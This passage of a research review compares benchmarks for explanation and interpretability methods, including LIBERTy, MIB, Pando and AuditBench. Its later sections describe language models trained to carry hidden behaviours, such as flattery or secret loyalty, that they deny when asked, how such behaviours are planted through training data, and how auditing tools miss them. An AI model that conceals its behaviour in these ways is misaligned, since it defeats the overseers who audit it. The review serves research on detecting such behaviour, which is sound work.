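| Predicted effect of a degree | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
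| Predicted effect of volunteering | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| **Predicted difference** | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.07 |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67, even though the predicted effects are far too small. Random guessing would give about 0.5 if ties are rare.

### Three datasets, five models, eight methods

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
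| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues trained three small models (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on each task and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They then tested eight explanation methods.

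Five of the methods use matching and average the model's outputs on three matched texts. They differ in how they measure similarity. For the generation method, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro edited each text, with instructions to keep the confounders fixed and a reminder that other concepts might change as a result. LEACE is a linear erasure method, which removes every linear trace of a concept from a model's representation. The eighth method combines ConceptSHAP with TCAV and only ranks concepts across a whole dataset, so it doesn't appear in this table of average results:

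| Method | Error (low is good) | Order-faithfulness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | **0.34** | **0.74** |
| Matching, probabilities of concept labels | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, exact concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
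| Linear erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The last row covers far fewer cases than the others. Erasing a symptom makes sense because a patient can lack it, but erasing someone's gender or age does not, so Toker and colleagues ran LEACE only on the disease posts and the three trained models. On those cases, generated counterfactuals had an average error of 0.59 and an order score of 0.47, so the two methods were closer than they appear in the table.

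The results were similar for ranking concepts across whole datasets. Matching with the task-trained encoder ordered 78% to 88% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. ConceptSHAP ordered 33% to 45% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

### Why did the ranking reverse?

On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the best matching method. On LIBERTy, they had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reference texts. People and language models both tend to edit as little as possible, so a language model can do well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. In LIBERTy, an explanation has to reflect the process that produced the data. Matched texts come from that process, but a language model's edits rest on its own assumptions.

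An earlier experiment by Gat and colleagues helps to separate two parts of this account. They built a second benchmark from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, where GPT-4 edited each tweet to suggest an author of a different age, gender or job. The references were therefore synthetic, but they were still edits. Generated counterfactuals won again, with an error of 0.39 compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. So replacing human writers with a language model doesn't by itself reverse the ranking. Whether someone edits the original text or writes a new one seems to matter more. (OpenAI's models wrote both the references and the generated counterfactuals in that test, which may have helped.)

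Another candidate is the difference between direct and total effects. CEBaB's editors kept the other concepts fixed, while LIBERTy lets them change. Gat and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-4 was inconsistent about this. When they told it to weaken a patient's cough and mentioned that a cough could affect a sore throat, it sometimes changed the sore throat too and sometimes left it unchanged.

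If this were the main problem, generated counterfactuals should do best where few concepts affect others. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept, so a minimal edit to one of them is what the equations require. Yet the generated texts did worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order score of 0.36. Different effects may explain some of the errors on the other two datasets, but not this result.

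The instructions to Gemini made little difference either. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the personal statements. In their table, the error is 0.54 for a prompt called "Fix All", which despite its name allows other concepts to change, and 0.57 for the prompt that distinguishes mediators from confounders, although they say the latter worked best. The best matching method had a far lower error, 0.28, for the same models and texts.

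The matching method's encoder probably explains part of the gap. It is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as the models under test, one of which is also a DeBERTa model. Its lead shrinks as the explained model becomes less like it:

| Explained model | Error of the best matching method | Error of generated counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
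| Qwen-2.5 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.58 |

For GPT-4o on the personal statements, generated counterfactuals had the lower error, 0.43 compared with 0.50, though their order score was slightly worse. The encoder's resemblance to the explained models doesn't fully explain the results, because a general sentence encoder with no such connection also beat generation on average. It is also unclear why an encoder trained on the task did so well here, since the equivalent encoder was among the worst on CEBaB.

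Matching had another advantage because GPT-4o wrote both the matched texts and the reference texts, while Gemini wrote the edits. If a model responds to differences between the two writing styles, the edits will look less accurate. The advantage may be small, since an edit normally leaves most of GPT-4o's text in place. Repeating the experiment with edits by GPT-4o would be an easy way to find out how large it is.

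Perhaps the most important difference is how much of the text changes. In one disease post, the intervention removes a slight weakness, which an editor would do by deleting the sentence about feeling tired. GPT-4o instead rewrote most of the post, added a remark about the author's fulfilling job, and still described the author as finding it "difficult to keep up with" two children's energy. The reference effect includes the model's response to all these changes, which an editor cannot predict. A matched text is also a complete new post written by GPT-4o, so it may share some of the same patterns.

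The results for Llama suggest that incidental rewording can matter a lot. On the nurse interviews, its output changed by almost the same amount for every concept, between 0.208 and 0.227, and the five matching methods had order scores between 0.50 and 0.56. This is roughly what would happen if the rewording caused most of the change in output and the concepts caused very little.

Ties may also have lowered the scores of the generated counterfactuals. Their order score for Llama on the disease posts was only 0.10, far below what guessing would give, and it is hard to see how a method could get the order backwards so reliably. But if two small edits both left Llama's output unchanged, the predicted difference would be zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign. The average score doesn't distinguish such ties from real reversals.

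The evidence supports a broader version of Toker and colleagues' explanation. On both CEBaB and LIBERTy, the winning method obtained its texts in much the same way as the benchmark obtained its references. A developer therefore can't conclude from either ranking that one method is more faithful in general.

### Synthetic data again

LIBERTy returns to artificial data, which Abraham and colleagues had criticised earlier comparisons for using. Its texts are much richer than drawings of coloured bars, but GPT-4o wrote them, and the equations are only loosely based on real statistics. For example, one equation unrealistically sets a person's education to 0.4 times the sum of three numbers.

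Toker and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model, not to the world. A model may rely on real causes or on accidental correlations, and a good explanation should describe the model correctly in both cases. They also note that language models write a growing share of real texts.

The reply works well against the objection that a model may not have learned the planted rule. The reference effect comes from running the model on both texts, so it is correct for that model and pair of texts even if the equations are absurd.

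This approach works less well for total effects, which depend on the equations as well as the model. For example, the screening model ignores gender but adds 0.3 for a degree. If Toker and colleagues had left gender out of the equation for education, the applicant would also have had a high-school education as a man, and the reference effect of gender would have fallen from 0.3 to zero, even though the model was the same. An explanation method therefore has to be right about both the equations and the model. With real texts, the equations are unknown. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which also uses counterfactuals written by language models, acknowledges that the true causal model generally can't be validated and that its results depend on the assumed one.

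Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic concepts, possibly because of its safety training. For the personal statements, its sensitivity to gender was only 0.208, compared with 0.432 for DeBERTa. But for the nurse interviews, its sensitivity to race was 0.724, the highest of the five models. In LIBERTy's equations, race influences the department where a nurse works, and GPT-4o responded strongly to the department (1.203). These numbers therefore can't show whether it responded to race itself, but an edit that changed only the nurse's race could.

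The reply also doesn't show that the ranking of methods will carry over to other texts. Toker and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to state the concepts explicitly, so one applicant announces a "low socioeconomic background", which few real applicants would do. A small model trained on only 500 examples could identify the concept values with 90% to 96% accuracy. Methods that match texts by their concept labels benefit from this explicitness and might do worse on texts that only hint at the concepts.

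*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from partly the same group, used LIBERTy's disease posts but not its counterfactual pairs or scores. The researchers asked three language models to classify texts and name the concepts that distinguish the classes. Each model then wrote chains of counterfactual texts, changing one concept at a time and discarding any text in which too many other concepts had changed. The researchers used the results to work out a graph of how the concepts lead to the model's prediction.

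On the disease posts, all three models named much the same concepts, and these matched the symptoms in LIBERTy's equations. When the models classified real film reviews or chose the better of two answers to a Reddit question, they named different concepts. LIBERTy gives every explanation method the right list of concepts in advance, which is realistic only if such a list is easy to find, and on those two tasks the list evidently depended on the model.

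Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had no correct graph to compare theirs with, so they checked whether the concepts directly linked to a prediction predicted it well. For Gemini 2 Flash on the disease posts, those concepts predicted the model's answer 67% of the time, against an average of 61% for other sets of concepts. The same language model also wrote the texts, labelled the concepts and judged its own edits, so its mistakes could have affected every stage.

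Other researchers have compared effects in the same way to test language models' explanations of their own answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) measures how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer, and how much the model's explanation implies it should. The correlation between the two is the faithfulness score. In one question, the model must decide which of two women on a panel knew her material, and is told that one of them uses a wheelchair. If mentioning the wheelchair changes the answer but the explanation gives it no role, the score falls.

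## 2025 and 2026: testing methods that look inside language models

The tests on restaurant reviews and job applications changed the text that a model receives. White-box methods examine or change the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from the text on the way to an output. A researcher can set an activation to any value and run the rest of the network, without having to imagine how a review would read if the dinner had been different.

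The field still had no shared test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that researchers often compared new methods with older ones in improvised evaluations that may not generalise. Researchers also still had no known answer to score the methods against, because nobody knows exactly how a trained language model does a task.

Three terms come up throughout this work. Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations (its internal values) on one input with those from another input, to see whether the output changes. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that is supposed to do a particular task by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that people can understand each feature.

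### The same pairs for everyone

MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, supplies pairs of original and counterfactual inputs, so that every method faces the same interventions. It has four main tasks:

- completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt gives the colour
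- answering multiple-choice science questions from school tests

Mueller and colleagues ran the tasks on four language models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Other researchers can submit methods to two public leaderboards, which score them on private test data.

The pairs have to be the same for everyone because the choice of counterfactual partly determines the question. The sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary". Here are two possible counterfactuals:

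| Counterfactual | Correct ending |
|---|---|
| When Anna and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Anna |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | John |

Suppose one component of the model detects which name occurs twice. That name is John in both the original and the sentence about Anna, so the component should behave similarly in both. Patching it would change almost nothing, and a method using this pair would probably leave it out of the circuit. In the other counterfactual the repeated name is Mary, so patching the same component could change the answer. Both results would be correct, but the first concerns how the model picks Mary over a name that isn't in the original sentence, while the second concerns how it picks Mary over John. The effect of good food was ambiguous in the same way, because its size depended on whether the alternative was bad food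 or no mention of food.

Patching has an advantage over deletion because each component only takes values that it has on some input. The combination of values may still be one that no sentence would produce, since some come from one sentence and the rest from another.

### Two scores for a circuit

To test a circuit, MIB leaves its components alone and patches everything outside it with values from the counterfactual. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still give the original answer. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the counterfactual one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

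$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything patched. Say the full model puts "Mary" 4 points ahead of "John", and the fully patched model puts her 4 points behind. A circuit that puts her 2 points ahead has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out components that normally work against the right answer, Mary might be 6 points ahead, which gives 1.25. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, and Mueller and colleagues found that earlier papers had mixed up two purposes. They therefore use two scores, each covering circuits of many sizes:

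$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's connections. They measure $f$ at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% and estimate the areas from those measurements. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, including the effects of components that hurt performance, so lower is better. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.25 at most sizes and another's have 0.95, the first method would do better on CPR and the second on CMD.

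The table gives CMD for some of the methods. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them one by one. Information flow routes keep a connection, without any intervention, if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
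|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components only | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The differences between methods are large, which is encouraging after the deletion tests. Methods that keep or drop whole components do badly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections, so their circuits can't be as small.

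Patching each connection in turn gives its exact effect, but this method didn't always score best either. On the name sentences, its distance was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where the fast approximation with integrated gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the exact method on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many connections together. The three-word review had the same problem, since "delicious" and "tasty" could each stand in for the other.

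The best circuits also came from methods that used the same counterfactual inputs as the test. When plain attribution patching replaced activations with averages instead, its CMD was worse in all 11 combinations of task and model. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because finding a circuit with counterfactual inputs is similar to how they score it.

They also trained one model to contain a known circuit, to check directly whether a method scored the right connections higher than the wrong ones. On this measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the version with averages scored 0.78 and the version with counterfactual inputs scored 0.73. The difference is small and comes from a single model, but it suggests that part of the counterfactual version's advantage on the main test comes from matching the test.

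### Looking for the carried digit

MIB's other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular concept. For example, people adding 17 and 25 carry a 1 from the units to the tens, but they have nothing to carry when adding 30 and 47. If some activations in the model hold the carried digit, copying them from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

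In general, the researcher proposes a simple algorithm $H$ that uses a variable $X$, and a method picks out the features $\Pi$ of the network $N$ that are supposed to hold $X$. The score is the share of input pairs where changing $X$ in the algorithm and $\Pi$ in the network gives the same answer:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left\{H_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)\right\}$$

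where $b$ is the original input, $c$ is the counterfactual that supplies the new value, and $D$ is the set of pairs. These are some of the scores, in per cent, averaged over the layers of each model:

| Method | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 68 | 47 |
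| Selected principal components | 64 | 62 | 37 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| All activations at once | 43 | 53 | 35 |

(The positions come from the easier science questions, and the continents from an older dataset about cities that MIB includes. "Neurons" here means single numbers in the list of activations.)

Distributed alignment search scored highest in almost every case. It learns which directions in the activations to swap by training directly on the score, with the proposed algorithm supplying the targets, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for methods without this supervision. The comparison of neurons with sparse autoencoder features is fairer, because the same procedure selected from both. The autoencoder features were no better than the neurons and often worse, although they were designed to be more meaningful units. This is evidence against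 using them to locate a concept that someone has already defined, but it doesn't test whether they help people discover concepts nobody had thought of.

The low scores for the carried digit are harder to interpret. For Gemma-2, every method scored at chance. Mueller and colleagues say the methods may have failed, or Gemma-2 may add numbers without carrying. The benchmark results can't settle which, because the algorithm being tested for is the researchers' guess at how the model works. Testing the methods against a known answer would require a model that someone had built to use a particular algorithm.

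### A competition with four teams

Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a public competition on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams, and only one team entered the track on concepts. On the name sentences for GPT-2, one team combined four existing methods and raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients. Another team did especially well on CMD, partly by discarding connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others.

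Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the score. Among the baselines on the colour questions for Llama-3.1, integrated gradients for whole components had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.00 for plain attribution patching on connections. Attribution patching did better on CMD, where lower is better, with 0.09 compared with 0.33. Unlike many disagreements between deletion metrics, this one was intended, because MIB's two scores serve different purposes.

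The new entries in the track on concepts extended distributed alignment search with non-linear functions. This raised the average score from 58% to 70% for one concept in Llama-3.1, the country a city is in. But Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible functions can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't use. A higher score might mean that the method learned the concept during its own training instead of finding it in the model.

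MIB is the closest thing to a shared test for these methods, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that the field still lacks widely accepted standards. Developers of sparse autoencoders, for example, compare them on how well they reconstruct activations, while developers of circuit methods focus on faithfulness or speed.

### Models with a planted secret

To test a method against a known answer, researchers can train a model to have a particular behaviour and check whether the method finds it. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of them. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An AI agent then investigates each model with a choice of tools.

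Their most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. But if an investigator can discover the secret by asking enough questions, success with a white-box tool may be due to the questions rather than the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and built a benchmark to control for it.

They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. One group of models recommends whether to buy a car, given its brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. Each rule uses one to four of these ten fields. An invented example of a two-field rule is to buy a Toyota if it costs less than $50,000 and a BMW if it costs more. The rules needn't be sensible, so an investigator can't guess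 them from knowing about cars.

The models also differ in how they explain themselves. Suppose the model recommends a cheap Toyota:

- **Faithful:** the model adds that the reason is the brand and the price.
- **Unfaithful:** it confidently gives fields that the rule doesn't use, such as the leather interior and the number of seats.
- **No explanation:** its training contained only the answers "yes" and "no".

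The test then has three steps:

1. GPT-5.1 sees ten random cars with the model's decisions, and in most cases the output of one tool for the same ten cars. It writes down what it thinks the rule is.
2. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cars.
3. The score is the share of those 90 decisions that match the model's.

Because the ten decisions are the same for every tool, any improvement has to come from the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on it. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new car and $Y$ the model's decision on it. With the best possible use of all this information, the gain in accuracy from the tool satisfies

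$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision, beyond what the investigator already has. If the model has truthfully stated its whole rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. If $I$ is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain is at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points.

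### When does a look inside help?

This table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, for each of the three kinds of model. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
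| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a refined gradient method. The logit lens turns activations from the middle of the network into words, as if those activations came from the final layer.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, the explanation alone did better than any tool, though the two gradient methods still beat the ten decisions alone. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient methods did best, scoring about 3 to 5 points above the ten decisions alone. The remaining tools made almost no difference in any of the three cases, although they had full access to the network.

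A gain of 3 to 5 points is modest, and some of it doesn't require looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generates many possible rules, keeps those that fit the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, about as well as plain gradients. The program has an unfair advantage because the form of the rules is built into it, but its scores show that GPT-5.1 wasn't using all the information in the ten decisions.

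The gradient methods helped the investigator identify the fields more than they helped with the full rule. Relevance patching scored 78.4% for models without explanations, compared with 61.6% for the ten decisions alone, on a measure that rewards naming the right fields and penalizes naming wrong ones. An investigator that knows price matters must still work out the threshold, and ten cars don't narrow it down much.

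To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance that each tool gave to the car fields with two possible values. For relevance patching, whether a field was in the rule explained about 56% of the variation in its importance. For the logit lens, it explained 2%, while the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens therefore tends to show that the model has registered the car's brand, whether or not the brand affects the decision.

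They then let an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. It tried 78 variants, and the best improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

Pando's models all learned their planted rules from many similar examples. Problems in real models presumably arise in less obvious ways, from examples scattered through ordinary training data, so a tool that finds planted problems may not find real ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting matters.

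The researchers chose three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, recommending Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven methods to train small language models to show these behaviours, producing 61 models. Some models learned from example answers, some from documents written to contain the behaviour, and others from preference training, where the model sees two answers and learns to favour one. In the most realistic version, the researchers added examples of the behaviour to the original model's preference data and repeated that stage of its training.

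A strong behaviour may be easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until the variants showed each behaviour about equally often. Most variants' rates were within 6 percentage points of the realistic version's. The models also showed few signs of the behaviours in ordinary conversation, except for two models trained on documents about submarines. The main results exclude those two.

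They made 96 further models by distillation, in which a fresh model (the student) learns from the answers of one that already has the behaviour (the teacher). The table shows how often activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led an investigator to the right behaviour:

| How the behaviour got into the model | Average success |
|---|---|
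| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, realistic preference data only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

The same tool looks fairly good or nearly useless depending on the method used to make the test model, even though the models behave alike. The order of the training examples had little effect, so the difference isn't just luck in training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are written in an odd style that leaves traces in the model, and that a student model avoids these traces because it learns from its teacher's normal way of answering.

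Szablewski and colleagues found no simple rule for making a test harder. An earlier study had found that mixing unrelated text into the training data made behaviours harder to find, but in eight comparisons with activation oracles, the team found that it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made no real difference in four. The ranking of training methods also often changed when the team switched to another behaviour or base model.

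Most of the better results also depended on comparing the trained model's activations with those of the original model. Developers looking for a problem in a new commercial model often have no version that is identical except for that problem.

### Damage from the training

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, argued for more natural model organisms, and in October Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed a set of checks. Besides confirming that the behaviour is present, and absent when nothing should trigger it, they compare the model with the original in four respects:

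| Check | Measurement | Result for an undamaged model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | Same as the original |
| Conversation | Score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades the answers | Same as the original |
| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original's | 50% (guessing) |
| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from the change in activations that relate to the planted behaviour | 0% |

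They convert each result to a scale where 1 means no difference from the original. For example, if the judge is right in a fraction $d$ of cases, the score for natural reasoning is $2(1-d)$, capped at 1.

Pando's car models did badly on some of these checks. Among the models with one-field rules and no explanations, the judge recognised the reasoning 77.5% of the time, a score of 0.45. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car models on the same rules with preference training, and the judge's success rate for the one-field rules fell to 53%. When they asked one of the released models to explain a decision, it produced no output. This made asking the model look less useful, compared with white-box tools, than it would have with a model that responded normally.

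They then used 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues to check whether damage affects what the tools find. When the logit lens was applied to a model without the original for comparison, its success correlated with the model's general knowledge (+0.76), conversation (+0.61) and natural reasoning (+0.58). These are rank correlations within each type of behaviour, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

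The less damaged models were easier to read, which is surprising because training that damages a model might be expected to leave cruder, more visible traces. The result is also narrow, since the same three checks did not significantly predict success for activation oracles, or for the logit lens when the original model was available for comparison. The training method may explain most of the result, because the models from preference training were both less damaged and easier to read with the logit lens.

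The submarine models show how much this depends on the tool. Activation oracles worked poorly on the model given realistic preference training, but that model had the highest logit lens score of the five. The score was still tiny, since words that a judge considered relevant received less than 0.1% of the probability. The most frequent of these words at one layer was "/sub", which also occurs in web addresses and code, so part of the score may have nothing to do with submarines.

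The retrained Pando models give better evidence, because both models in each pair have the same rule. The logit lens improved most for the models whose knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. In one example, the rule depended mainly on the brand. With the released model, the investigator usually concluded that only the price mattered and predicted 56% of decisions correctly. When the retrained model rejected a BMW, "BMW" appeared much closer to the top of the logit lens output. The investigator then usually named both brand and price, and accuracy rose to 76%.

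Keeping the rule the same proved necessary. When Wang and colleagues compared the released models with each other, investigators did better on the models with more general knowledge. This was true even of investigators who had seen only the ten decisions, all of them correct applications of the model's rule, so the model's general knowledge couldn't have helped them.

The correlations arose because some rules are simpler than they look. Two fields with two values each have four combinations. If two of those combinations mean "yes", there are six ways to choose them, and four of the six depend on only one field. Half of the 20 two-field rules that Wang and colleagues checked reduced to one field. A simple rule is easier to guess and does less damage when a model learns it. Once the researchers accounted for this simplicity, the correlations mostly disappeared.

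Wang and colleagues also trained their own models to answer medical questions with a bias, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. Among the 163 models that had learned their bias properly, whether a more natural model was easier or harder to read depended on the bias. For race, the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more in models that kept more medical knowledge (+0.49). For gender, it revealed less in models that were better at conversation (−0.40).

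To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over copying example answers. They advise against mixing in ordinary conversations without a specific reason, because in their tests this made the model's reasoning easier to recognise. They also recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one model biased by the patient's age, $q = 0.8$ left the bias about as strong as before and moved the other scores closer to the original's. At $q = 0.6$ and below, the bias was too weak for the model to be a useful test.

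### How far a ranking carries

Zhong and colleagues concede that their models are simpler than real ones, but argue that this makes the failures more informative, because a tool that can't find a rule about ten clearly labelled fields is unlikely to uncover something subtle in a large commercial model. The reasoning is sound as long as the test is easier in every way that matters to the tool. Short rules and labelled fields make it easier, but the damage from training may make it harder, as results from the retrained models suggest for the logit lens. The logit lens's failure on Pando is therefore weaker evidence of how it would do on an undamaged model.

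The failure is more convincing for sparse autoencoders. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between repairing the models and better results from autoencoder features. When Zhong and colleagues tested the features without the two GPT models in between, the features distinguished the fields in the rule from the others no better than chance. Counting MIB, the features have failed to beat a much simpler alternative in two quite different tests. But both tests covered only variables that the researchers had already chosen.

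A good result is harder to generalize, because the methods that did best were well suited to the form of the test, as the counterfactual texts were on CEBaB and LIBERTy. Gradient methods did best on Pando, where the answer is a list of input fields, and gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. They may be less useful for a behaviour like a secret loyalty, which doesn't correspond to particular words in the prompt. Distributed alignment search did best on MIB after training on the measure used to score it.

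How well a ranking of methods generalizes also depends on what the test models were meant to represent. A commenter on the online post *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which must be hard but can be unrealistic, from models built to resemble a real situation, which needn't be hard. A tool that succeeds on the worst case should also work on milder ones, but it is difficult to know which case is worst. Szablewski and colleagues found that the realistic models were among the hardest for activation oracles, but when Wang and colleagues reran the logit lens on the submarine models, it scored highest on the realistic one.

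A developer choosing a tool can therefore put some trust in a ranking that holds across several behaviours, base models and training methods when the behaviours are equally strong. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks test tools this way as standard and include distilled models, which are hard cases that take few resources to make. Their models have only about a billion parameters and harmless behaviours, so a tool that passed would still need testing on larger models that conceal harmful behaviour.
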